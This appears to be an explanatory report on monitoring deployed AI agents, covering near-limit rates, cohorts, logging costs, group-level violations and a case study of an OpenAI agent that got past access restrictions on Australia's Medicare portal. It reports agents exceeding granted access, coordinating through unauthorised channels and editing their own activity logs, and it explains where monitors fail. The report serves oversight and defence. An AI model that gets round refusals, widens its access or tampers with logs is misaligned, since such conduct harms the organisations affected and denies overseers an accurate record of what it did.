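The choice of shares matters more when the two groups' rates move in opposite directions. Suppose the supervised rate falls to 0.10% and the autonomous rate rises to 1.30%. The standardised rate then falls from 0.28% to 0.22% with the first month's shares, but rises from 0.60% to 0.70% with the second month's. An operator who publishes a standardised rate should therefore state the shares and give the rate for each group.

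The standardised rate can fall without the operator having less to worry about. In the original example, the agents made 195 more near-limit actions in the second month, and each may need a review. If removing supervision makes an agent more likely to approach a limit, the change of mix is part of the problem, and standardisation removes its effect from the rate. The operator needs the overall rate to judge exposure and the standardised rate to judge whether agents under the same kind of supervision behaved differently.

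Standardisation can also show an improvement that did not happen. Suppose the operator moves 40,000 of the supervised actions to autonomous agents, and 100 of these are near-limit, a rate of 0.25%. If every action turns out as it would have before, the total is still 280 near-limit actions. But the supervised rate falls from 0.20% to 0.16%, because the remaining work is safer than the work that moved. The autonomous rate falls from 1.00% to 0.40%, because the new work is much safer than the old. The standardised rate therefore falls from 0.28% to 0.184%, although the agents' behaviour has not changed. Grouping actions by type of task as well as by supervision makes this error less likely, because the operator then compares similar work.

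### Cohorts and withdrawn agents

Another solution is to follow a cohort over time, meaning a group of agents that started in the same period, such as all the agents an operator launched in June. Agents added later can't affect the June cohort's near-limit rate.

Growth in Claude Code's user base can change the overall auto-approval rate even if existing users behave as before. Suppose existing users auto-approve 40% of their sessions. If new users run the same number of sessions and auto-approve 20% of them, the overall rate falls to 30%. Users would appear to have become more cautious, but the cohort of existing users would still be at 40%.

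Comparing cohorts can also help explain a change. If the June and July cohorts both have more near-limit actions in August, the operator should look for something that affected both that month, such as an unannounced model change or a sale. If each cohort's rate rises in its third month of use, the cause is more likely something that builds up with age, such as the agents' stored notes. Both kinds of cause can act at once, and the operator may need several more cohorts to tell them apart.

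When operators withdraw agents from a cohort, they can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose an operator runs ten agents that each make 10,000 actions a month. Nine have a near-limit rate of 0.2% and one has a rate of 2%, so the overall rate is 0.38%. If the operator withdraws the worst agent, the overall rate falls to 0.2%. The operator has reduced its exposure, but none of the remaining agents has improved.

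An operator might try to avoid this by comparing only the agents that remain in both months, but this can create the opposite error if the withdrawn agents were merely unlucky. Suppose 100 agents make 1,000 actions each and all have a true rate of 0.2%. By chance, about 14 of them will have four or more near-limit actions in the first month. If the operator withdraws those 14, the remaining 86 will have a first-month average of only 0.16%, because the agents with the highest counts were removed. The next month their rate returns to 0.2%, so they appear to have become about 27% worse.

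The operator can avoid this second bias by using the first month to decide which agents to withdraw, then comparing the remaining agents between the second and third months. It should also report how many agents it withdrew and their last known rate, so readers can see how much of any fall in the overall rate came from withdrawals.

### Who can see what

Following a cohort requires knowing which actions belong to the same agent. Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests to its public API into a session. It could examine each tool call with the context supplied in the request, but it could not follow an agent's behaviour over time. If a refund agent settled a $900 claim with two $450 payments in separate requests, Anthropic might not be able to tell that the payments were for the same claim. It also could not find the lowest margin in a session or follow the agents that a customer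 launched in June.

About 0.8% of the sampled calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The true share may be lower, because staff who checked the method found that Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved. However, a customer may have a person check the agent's work later, which Anthropic cannot see.

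Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. An operator that gives its agents harder work could therefore end up supervising them less without deciding to.

The sample also gives more weight to agents that make more calls. An agent that makes 200 calls per task will appear 20 times as often as one that makes ten, for the same number of tasks. Some of the calls with the highest risk scores seemed to come from security tests, which Anthropic could not reliably distinguish from real use.

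Companies that run agents can see data that the model supplier can't. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined usage records from Claude Code with data on what developers produced on GitHub. It defined a turn as the span between one human input and the next. An operator needs to check such definitions before comparing its own figures with published ones.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report also known as NIST AI 800-4, describes this division of information as a general problem. For the report, the American standards agency NIST held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues found that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information needed for monitoring. In the refund agent example, the model supplier sees the requests, the shop sees the orders, and the payment company sees the payments. Privacy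 law or promises to customers may prevent them from combining their records. Companies may also not know about every agent in use, because employees use AI services through personal accounts too.

### From 27% to 65% "action" tools

Outside researchers often have to rely on less direct evidence. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite a rise in the share of "action" tools from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Action tools let an agent change something, for example by editing a file or making a payment. The figure doesn't show that agents now spend most of their tool calls changing things, because the primary study measured something else.

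The figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and human checkers agreed with 81% of its classifications.

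Only 36% of the published tools were action tools. The 65% is a share of downloads, and Stein could match downloads to 3,854 of the servers. The calculation counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has 15 action tools and five for reading pages, each download counts as 15 action uses and five perception uses, even if the agent only reads pages.

Download counts also miss some uses and overstate others. They exclude many remotely hosted servers and connectors built into chatbots. A developer who installs the same server on 50 new virtual machines may add 50 downloads, while one who installs it once and uses it every day adds one. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out rather than which ones companies use routinely.

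The starting figure of 27% is from the month MCP was released. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in early 2026, so the two percentages describe very different populations of users. The study is good evidence that developers increasingly download servers that let agents act, but it does not show that 65% of tool calls are actions or that any particular agent has become more prone to act.

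Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer, and these make near-limit monitoring harder. A request to a payment tool usually includes the amount, so a monitor can calculate the margin below the limit, but a request to click a "refund" button in a browser may contain only the position of the click. If a refund agent switched to a browser and the monitor ignored those clicks, the agent's measured near-limit rate could fall to zero while it kept making the same refunds.

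### Identifiers and common standards

An agent identifier is a label that stays with an agent and shows which actions belong to it. Operators can create their own identifiers, but those that work across companies are not yet standardised or mature, according to Rao and colleagues. They also cite a warning that an identifier that reveals nothing about the user by itself could still expose the user if someone combines it with times and details of the agent's activity.

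An identifier helps with drift detection only if it comes with a history of changes to the agent. Suppose the refund shop replaces the model in one of its agents. If the shop gives the agent a new identifier, the old agent seems to have been withdrawn and a new one launched. If it keeps the identifier but doesn't record the new model, the change looks like unexplained drift. To avoid both problems, the shop could keep the identifier and record the model, instructions, tools and permission settings with each action.

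Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that they had no standards for judging their monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. These are opinions from invited experts, so they don't show how common each problem is, and the workshops took place in spring 2025, before much of the growth described here. But standards are still lacking. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for logging agents' actions, but according to MongoDB, a database company, these were still in development in mid-2026 and had changed in nearly every release. If an update starts to log each retry as a separate action, an operator's near-limit rate can change suddenly.

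### The cost of keeping records

Keeping enough detail for these comparisons costs money. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, says monitoring systems can cost about as much as running the agents. It gives the example of a bank that uses agents to check new customers' identities and credit histories. The report argues that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and message between agents would be impractical, and that different companies would hold parts of the record.

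They recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents more closely and record less about the others. Partnership on AI suggests basing the level of monitoring on how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has. By these criteria, an agent that transfers money needs closer monitoring than one that summarises meetings.

Srikumar and Nguyen also point to sampling in network security, where a company might log one packet of data in 1,000. Sampling at that rate would often miss near-limit actions entirely. If the refund shop logged one refund in 1,000, it would have about ten records from a month of 10,000 refunds. If 1.2% of refunds were near the limit, there would be an 89% chance that the ten records included none of them.

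The shop can get an exact rate with less storage by counting all refunds and keeping full records only of those above $475. To standardise the rate or follow cohorts, it also needs separate totals for each type of task, permission setting, model version and launch month, which take up very little space. A small random sample of ordinary refunds would let it check for changes that the near-limit count misses.

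For judged limits, the operator must run a classifier to find which actions are near the limit. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic reduced the extra computation for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by giving all traffic a quick check and analysing only suspicious traffic in detail. A near-limit rate based on the detailed scores would leave out any action that the quick check wrongly cleared. The operator can estimate how many actions the quick check misses by sending a random sample of cleared actions for detailed analysis.

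A change in monitoring can also look like drift. If the shop starts examining all of its furniture agent's actions after finding a problem, it will probably record more near-limit actions even if the agent behaves as before. The shop can avoid this by analysing the same small percentage of every agent's actions each month, whatever their risk level, and using only that sample to compare months.

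## Agents that each keep the limits while the group breaks them

Some policy limits apply to what an operator's agents produce together. Fair-lending law, for example, can hold a bank responsible for the discriminatory effect of its whole pattern of approvals, even if every program involved passed its own tests. An operator who monitors how close each agent comes to its limits can miss such a violation, because no single action has to come close to one.

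### Two hundred lending programs that pass their own check

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 programs that approve or refuse loans. The applicants came from two groups with the same true creditworthiness. One group had thin files, meaning short credit records, so the programs' estimates for them were less certain. Each program subtracted a penalty for this uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

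Here λ measures how cautious the program is. The uncertainty was 0.30 for applicants with full files and 0.65 for those with thin files. Each program had to pass one local check, which required it to give the same decision to any two applicants with the same score.

Suppose a program approves loans for scores of 0.25 or more. Two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.50, but one has a full file and the other has a thin file. If λ is 0.3, the applicant with the full file scores 0.41 and the one with the thin file scores 0.305, so both get the loan. If λ rises to 0.6, their scores fall to 0.32 and 0.11, and only the applicant with the full file gets it. The program still passes its check, because the two scores are different.

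In the simulation, λ started at about 0.3, and all the programs adjusted it in response to the same signal about losses on the bank's loans. Over 400 steps, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, about eight times the researchers' limit of 5 points, even though no program ever failed its local check.

The researchers then added a control that measured the gap directly. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the control reduced the authority of a tenth of the programs and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points. The control relied on perfect, immediate information about the gap, which a bank would not have, and the researchers did not estimate what the control would cost in lost business.

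As in the same researchers' drift test, the programs were simple formulas, and the paper warns that the size of the effect will not carry over to real lending. A single program with the same formula, instead of 200, would also produce a gap, and anyone who compared its approval rates for the two groups would find it. The local check failed mainly because it tested consistency, while the limit was about approval rates. The shared signal made the problem worse by pushing every program in the same direction.

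### Fair steps that add up to an unfair process

Checking approval rates at every step would not solve the problem either. Suppose a bank uses three agents in sequence and requires each to pass thin-file applicants at a rate at least 80% of that for full-file applicants. Each agent passes 90% of the full-file applicants who reach it and 81% of the thin-file applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Across all three agents, the ratio falls to about 0.73, which is below 80% even though each agent meets its requirement.

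| After this step | Full-file applicants left | Thin-file applicants left | Ratio for this step | Ratio for the process so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Identity check | 900 | 810 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Affordability check | 810 | 656 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Fraud check | 729 | 531 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Every agent comfortably meets the limit, but the process as a whole falls below 0.80. To guarantee 0.80 over three steps, the bank would have to require about 0.93 at each. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result for a fairness standard called equal opportunity. Its example is hiring, where an employer first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire.

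The bank can also miss unfairness if it tests each agent separately on all the applicants. In an extreme case, half of each group has strong finances and half has weak finances. A faulty first agent passes the strong full-file applicants and the weak thin-file ones, and the second agent passes everyone with strong finances. In separate tests, each agent passes exactly half of each group, a perfect ratio of 1. Together they approve 500 full-file applicants and no thin-file ones. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) studied a different standard, that similar people should get similar treatment. They also found that two steps are enough for unlimited unfairness and that naive audits can miss it.

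*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) points out that steps that look unfair can also cancel out. If one agent passes 80% of full-file applicants and 60% of thin-file ones, and the next does the reverse, the process approves 48% of each group. Correcting only one of these agents would make the overall result less fair.

### Groups of language models

Language models that discuss a decision can influence one another, so their combined behaviour is harder to calculate. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) asked groups of three models to predict people's incomes or credit risk. They measured bias as the difference between accuracy for men and accuracy for women. On the income data, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had differences of 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 percentage points alone. When they discussed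 each case, the difference was 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on the discussion format. Another group of three had a smaller difference together than any of its members had alone.

Across all the groups, discussion usually reduced this bias slightly. The median change was a 3% fall on the income data and an 8% fall on the credit data. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the bias rose by at least 38% and 45%, respectively.

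These results are weaker evidence of a group effect than they appear. The income test used 488 people, so different answers for about five of them could move the accuracy gap by two points. The researchers also told models working alone not to give reasons but asked those in a discussion to explain their answers, so some of the change may come from writing out reasons rather than from the discussion.

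A mathematical result avoids these problems. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system when they exchange messages. An operator therefore can't rule out a group violation by testing the agents one at a time, however thoroughly. The proof doesn't show how often such failures happen.

### Giving a sequence of actions a probability of violation

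Some violations show up only in the combined record of several agents. For example, a bank may have to keep confidential takeover information away from its share traders. If its advisory agent reads such information and then delegates a task to a trading agent, both may stay within their permissions while the sequence breaks the rule.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy function for such cases. It takes four inputs: the agent's registered details, the steps it has taken, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what the operator's other agents have done. It returns π, the probability that the proposed action would break a particular policy. A list of permitted tools is a simple version that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1.

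When several policies apply, a policy engine (the software that evaluates them) combines their results:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

For three policies with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 5%, v is 7.8%. The formula gives the chance of breaking at least one policy only if the violations are independent. Suppose two policies both forbid sending customer data, and an email has a 50% chance of containing some. The true chance of a violation is 50%, but the formula gives 75%. The researchers warn that many policies with low scores could together block an action that none would block alone.

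For each task, they use the score at the last step because, they argue, it reflects everything the agent did earlier. This can go wrong under one of their own example policies, which scores an action by the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, but only if the action sends something outside the company. An agent that emails highly sensitive data outside the company might score 0.8 at that step, then 0 at the last step, when it saves a note. An operator could avoid this by using the task's highest score, just as a session's margin is the lowest margin reached during it.

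### Adding up small risks

An operator can then add up the scores of all its tasks to get the expected number of violations. Kaptein and colleagues suggest getting as much useful work as possible from the agents while keeping this sum within a risk budget.

Suppose an operator's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, each with a 0.02% chance of a violation. The expected number is

100,000 × 0.0002 = 20 violations a day

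No single task looks risky, since only one in 5,000 goes wrong. If the operator sends only tasks with a risk score above 1% for review, reviewers will see none of them. But if the tasks are independent, at least one violation a day is almost certain.

The accuracy of the sum depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues' own software produces severity ratings, and adding those up does not give a number of violations. If an agent sends 100 proper emails to clients and each scores 0.8 because it involves sensitive data, the sum is 80, although there were no violations.

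Small errors in low scores matter most because most tasks have low scores. Suppose 99,000 tasks have a score of 0.01% and the other 1,000 have a score of 1%. The operator expects about ten violations from each set. Reviewers can check the 1% score by reading all 1,000 of those tasks. But if the true rate among the other 99,000 is 0.05%, they contain about 50 violations, and the day's total is about 60 instead of 20. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 low-scoring tasks would contain no violations about 61% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that the 0.01% score is accurate.

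The policy engine can also score only the actions it observes. An agent that can run code might start another process or contact a payment service directly. Even if the engine records that the agent ran a script, it may not record what the script did. Updates to the shared record can arrive late, so two agents acting at almost the same moment may both get permission for actions that are forbidden in combination. The framework also assumes agents do not plan around the engine's thresholds. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, so nobody knows how much these gaps matter in practice.

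### Why the expected number understates a bad day

If the 100,000 tasks are independent, an operator that expects 20 violations a day will see between 12 and 29 on about 95% of days. A shared cause, such as a faulty tool update that reaches every agent, can produce the same average but a very different pattern.

Suppose each task has a 0.01% risk on an ordinary day, but on one day in 100 a shared fault raises it to 1.01%. The operator then expects ten violations on an ordinary day and 1,010 on a bad one. The average is

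0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,010 = 20

A team with enough reviewers for 20 violations a day would have spare time on most days and be overwhelmed on the day when many violations occur. Summing the scores doesn't reveal this risk, because expected values add up correctly whether or not the tasks are independent.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use expected shortfall to describe such risks. This is the average result over a chosen share of the worst days. Let p be the chance of a shared fault, M the extra violations it causes, μ the usual number, and t the share of worst days. If p is no larger than t, then for a large number of agents

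expected shortfall = M × p / t + μ

With M at 1,000, p at 0.01, μ at 10 and t at 0.05, the worst 5% of days average 210 violations, because they include four ordinary days with about ten violations for every bad day with 1,010. If the tasks were independent, the average would be only about 30.

Running more agents does not make a shared fault proportionally smaller. If the operator increases its work tenfold, random variation shrinks relative to the total, but the bad day has about 10,100 violations. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, use this result to argue against depending too heavily on one language model. They use illustrative numbers and don't estimate how often such faults occur.

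Agents can make a fault worse by responding to one another. In the same model, if each agent adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, total harm doubles. The doubling applies every day, so it doesn't by itself make bad days stand out. But if agents rely on their peers more under stress, bad days can stand out even though the agents share no underlying model.

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will refuse only one good applicant in ten billion. If they use the same algorithm, all ten will refuse one in ten. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even when that algorithm is the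 most accurate choice for each member and no unexpected fault occurs.

Agents that run on different models can still fail on the same tasks, because some tasks are harder than others, as Jo (2026) notes in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose two unrelated models each fail on 20% of tasks. If all tasks were equally hard and the models failed independently, both would fail on 4% of tasks. But if neither fails on the easy half and each independently fails on 40% of the hard half, both fail on 8%. Replacing one model with another that fails as often on the hard tasks would not reduce this overlap, so an operator should compare failures on tasks of similar difficulty before attributing them to a shared model.

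### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Agents can also break a group limit because of a shared cause, even when each does only what its operator allows. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a simulation of 50 agents that buy supplies for one company. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, with a limit on how often it ordered. The company was willing to risk $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. On ordinary days the agents bought at different times and stayed well within this amount.

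The simulation then sent all the agents the same alert about rising prices, which gave each a good reason to buy immediately. Every order was within the limits of the agent that placed it, but the company exceeded its risk limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With ten agents, the company stayed within its limit, but with 1,000 it exceeded the limit by a factor of 48.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared account that the agents cannot alter. Before each order, the software charges the account 52% of the price, an amount that covers the unrecoverable loss in 95% of cases. It refuses the order if the total would exceed $250,000. This kept the company within its limit in every run, but the software approved only 14% of the orders that followed the alert.

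The account failed when the alert also made losses larger. The company normally recovered 75% of an order's value. When the alert cut this to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the account still showed no problem. At 52% of the price, the account allows about $481,000 of orders. The company would lose $120,000 on those orders at the normal recovery rate, but $361,000 at the lower one.

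Raising the charge once the software detects the change helps only if the software reacts almost immediately. The burst of orders lasted 50 time steps. With a five-step delay, the company still exceeded its limit in 39% of runs, and with a ten-step delay it did no better than with no detector. An operator therefore can't rely on a drift alarm to stop a sudden burst, because much of the damage may be done before enough unusual actions accumulate to trigger the alarm.

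Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 records from two public sets of agent tests to find out whether real agents react alike. In one set, agents that encountered the same planted instruction then took the same type of external action, such as sending or deleting something, in 84% of runs on average. The analysis used broad categories, so some of these actions may have belonged to the users' own tasks. In the other set, the task largely determined which external action an agent took. That is partly what a competent agent should do, since a refund request ought to lead to a refund. The records support the idea that agents in the same situation act alike, but they come from separate test runs and do not show how often a live group of agents breaks a shared limit.

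### What an operator has to record about the group

An operator can detect these violations only if its records connect the agents' actions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend a register of agents and a map of the models, data, tools and signals they share. Kaptein and colleagues would store each proposed action with its score, the engine's decision and the version of the policy. The following minimum draws on these proposals and on the shared account that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose.

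| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each applicant's group, result at every step and final outcome | Three screening steps with ratios of 0.90 that give 0.73 together |
| Totals per customer, claim and day across all agents | Two agents that each refund $450 on the same $900 claim |
| Unrecoverable losses to which the agents have already committed the company | Fifty permitted orders that exceed the company's risk limit |
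| The model, instructions, tools, data and trigger behind each action | Violations on different tasks that share a cause |
| Each task's highest score, and a reviewer's verdict for a sample | Scores that do not match the true violation rate |
| Violations and near-limit actions per hour or day | Bursts that a monthly average hides |
| Payments or messages that the policy engine has no record of | Actions that bypass the engine |

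Some of these records are hard to get. A lender can see whether a credit file is thin, but it may not know an applicant's ethnicity, and errors in ethnicity labels would distort the ratio. The operator can find payments made outside the engine only by comparing its log with the payment company's.

Violations may not be independent even if a month passes without a spike. If a shared fault occurs on one day in 100, there is a 74% chance that a given 30 days will contain none. During those 30 days, the operator would see about ten violations a day and could conclude that the average is ten and the risk is steady. The operator can test for shared faults more directly by planting the same harmless instruction in documents that many agents read in a test environment, then counting how many follow it. If 40 out of 50 do, the operator should plan for a day on which most of its agents make the same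 mistake.

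## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI took almost two months to find the break-in and another month to report it, although it had logs that later let it reconstruct what the agent did. An operator can therefore keep detailed records of its agents' actions and still learn of a violation too late to stop it.

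### The break-in and the 83 days before OpenAI reported it

The agent ran on an experimental model inside OpenAI. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

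Researchers normally use the portal to look up totals that do not identify patients. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent began the same way, but when the portal blocked access to some information, it got around the restrictions and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

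| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
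| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in | 97 |

Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 54 days of the delay. OpenAI spent the next 29 days deciding what to report, because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. It then emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unnoticed for about 36 hours.

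The account was still not final after the extra month. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but according to Anews, OpenAI later said that it had. The government's first account changed too. On 24 September, Marles said the agents' contact with three other agencies' websites appeared entirely normal. Four days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government "websites", in the plural.

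### The October hearing and the new rules

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and said the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the break-in might not have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Services Australia's own monitoring had apparently not detected it in the 83 days before the email.

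In November, the government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by an AI system that its developers or users did not intend. A new regulator will be able to fine them. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the rules will set a time limit for reports, and companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a company that searches its logs thoroughly could be worse off than one that doesn't search them.

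Head Topics also reports that the agent broke no current law. The federal police gave a narrower reason for not investigating: nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Searching 50 petabytes of old logs

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. It had started the review after its agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. The review now covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and reaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. AI models running on about 7,000 GPUs do much of the reading.

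The review costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day. That is about $3 an hour for each GPU, so most of the bill may be for computing. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI expects the work to take months. At $500,000 a day, 90 days of work would cost $45 million, or about 90 cents per gigabyte.

An operator that read its logs every day might pay a similar price per gigabyte and would learn of incidents much sooner. Unlike an operator that searches only after an incident, it would also pay in months when nothing went wrong.

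By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The Indian Express describes the notices as warnings of potential unauthorised activity, and OpenAI's description includes cases in which models used internet access in unintended ways, so the figure is not a count of break-ins like the one at Medicare.

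The count is also incomplete, because the review is still running and the models reading the logs can miss incidents. OpenAI had notified six Australian government websites by early October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. If the models missed one incident in five, six discoveries would suggest one or two more in the logs already read.

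This correction doesn't work for a review that finds nothing, since zero divided by 0.8 is still zero. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar break-ins in Australia and found none. That result is less reassuring the higher the search's miss rate, which a company can estimate by planting records of known incidents in the logs and counting how many the search finds.

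A retrospective review can also make agents appear to have drifted when they haven't. OpenAI's agents accessed both the Medicare portal and a New South Wales government website in June, but OpenAI found the first incident by mid-August and the second on 29 September. A chart by date of discovery would show no incidents in June and a rise by September, entirely because of when OpenAI found them. Operators should date each incident by when it happened. Even then, if discovery usually takes two months, the count for the most recent two months will be too low.

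### A refusal followed by another attempt

Chetan Arora, who teaches software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, thinks monitoring should have caught the Medicare agent earlier. He told The Indian Express that an agent that looks for another route after being refused access is a "red flag, not routine background noise".

In Claude Code, however, agents are meant to look for another way after a denial, and auto mode pauses only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier blocks a force-push, most developers would want the agent to open a pull request instead, but an agent that force-pushes from an account with more privileges is evading the denial. Both agents tried another way after a refusal, so Arora's sign alone is not enough to tell them apart.

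In Claude Code, the operator's own classifier issues the denials, so the operator can count them. In the Medicare case, another organisation's server refused the agent, and the refusal would appear only in the reply to a tool call. A classifier that receives no tool outputs, like the one in auto mode, could receive the agent's next attempt but not the refusal before it. A monitor that reads the replies has to distinguish a refusal from a broken link or an overloaded server.

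### How many harmless retries the alarm would catch

There seems to be no published count of how often agents harmlessly retry after a refusal, so the numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose an operator's agents carry out a million tasks. In 100,000 of them, the agent meets a refusal and harmlessly tries another way, for instance by finding the same figures in a public report. In another 20, the agent meets a refusal and then gains access it should not have.

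An alarm that responds to every retry catches all 20 harmful runs but also flags the 100,000 harmless ones, so about one alert in 5,000 is real. At two minutes per alert, reviewers would need more than 3,300 hours. The operator can make the alarm more specific by adding conditions:

| What the alarm requires | Harmless runs flagged | Harmful runs flagged | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal, then another attempt | 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
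| The agent is also still after the same target | 30,000 | 19 | 1 in 1,580 |
| The new route would also give it wider access than it was granted | 600 | 17 | 1 in 36 |
| It has also met at least three refusals | 60 | 12 | 1 in 6 |

The value of each condition depends on how much more common it is in harmful runs than in harmless ones. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (share of harmful runs with the feature / share of harmless runs with it)

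Among runs that pursue the same target, wider access appears in 17 of 19 harmful runs (89%) but in 2% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 45. The ratio is about 3 for pursuing the same target and 7 for repeated attempts. Wider access is the most useful condition here because an agent that retries harmlessly usually takes a route already open to it.

Requiring three refusals removes nine tenths of the remaining false alerts but misses five harmful runs, including any in which the agent gains access on its second try. An operator might therefore pause a run as soon as the agent seeks wider access, and use the number of refusals to decide which paused runs to review first.

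In the Medicare case, the agent failed at one agency's website and moved to another's. A monitor would have treated these as attempts on the "same target" if it defined the target as the information the agent was looking for, but not if it defined the target as a website.

An operator could replace the assumed numbers by labeling a random sample of several hundred runs that contain a refusal. The sample would probably include no harmful runs, so the operator could also build a test website that refuses a request but leaves an improper route open, then count how often the agent takes that route and how often the alarm goes off when it does.

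### Four kinds of behaviour that monitors miss

Arora also listed four kinds of behaviour that he thinks current monitors are particularly likely to miss. The list is based on his expert judgement rather than measured miss rates, but there is a plausible explanation for each kind.

An agent that makes slow, persistent attempts may never trigger an alarm. For example, a rule that requires three refusals in a session will miss an agent that is refused once in each of thirty sessions, unless the monitor counts refusals across sessions.

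Coordination between agents may be visible only in the group as a whole. Arora cites the Hugging Face attack, in which roughly 700 agents ended up working together although none looked suspicious individually. OpenAI has confirmed that the models communicated through unauthorised channels.

An agent may edit its own activity logs. About one in five of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to do this, according to The Indian Express. Tampering threatens a retrospective review more than a live monitor, because the review depends entirely on the logs. An operator can reduce the risk by sending each log entry to storage that the agent cannot write to.

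Finally, an agent may use an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended. The Medicare agent seems to have done this, since researching public spending on the internet is a legitimate task. Counting calls to forbidden tools would have revealed nothing unusual.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

To check for wider access, the most useful condition in the worked example, a monitor needs a record of what access the agent was granted. Arora calls the limit of an agent's authority the "delegated-autonomy boundary" and argues that a monitor can be no better than the boundary it checks. He expects many organisations to install monitors without specifying what their agents may do, so the monitors will check behaviour against a vague, unwritten idea of what is acceptable. Without that specification, an agent's access can also widen step by step without anyone deciding that it should, as in the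 experiments on authorization drift.

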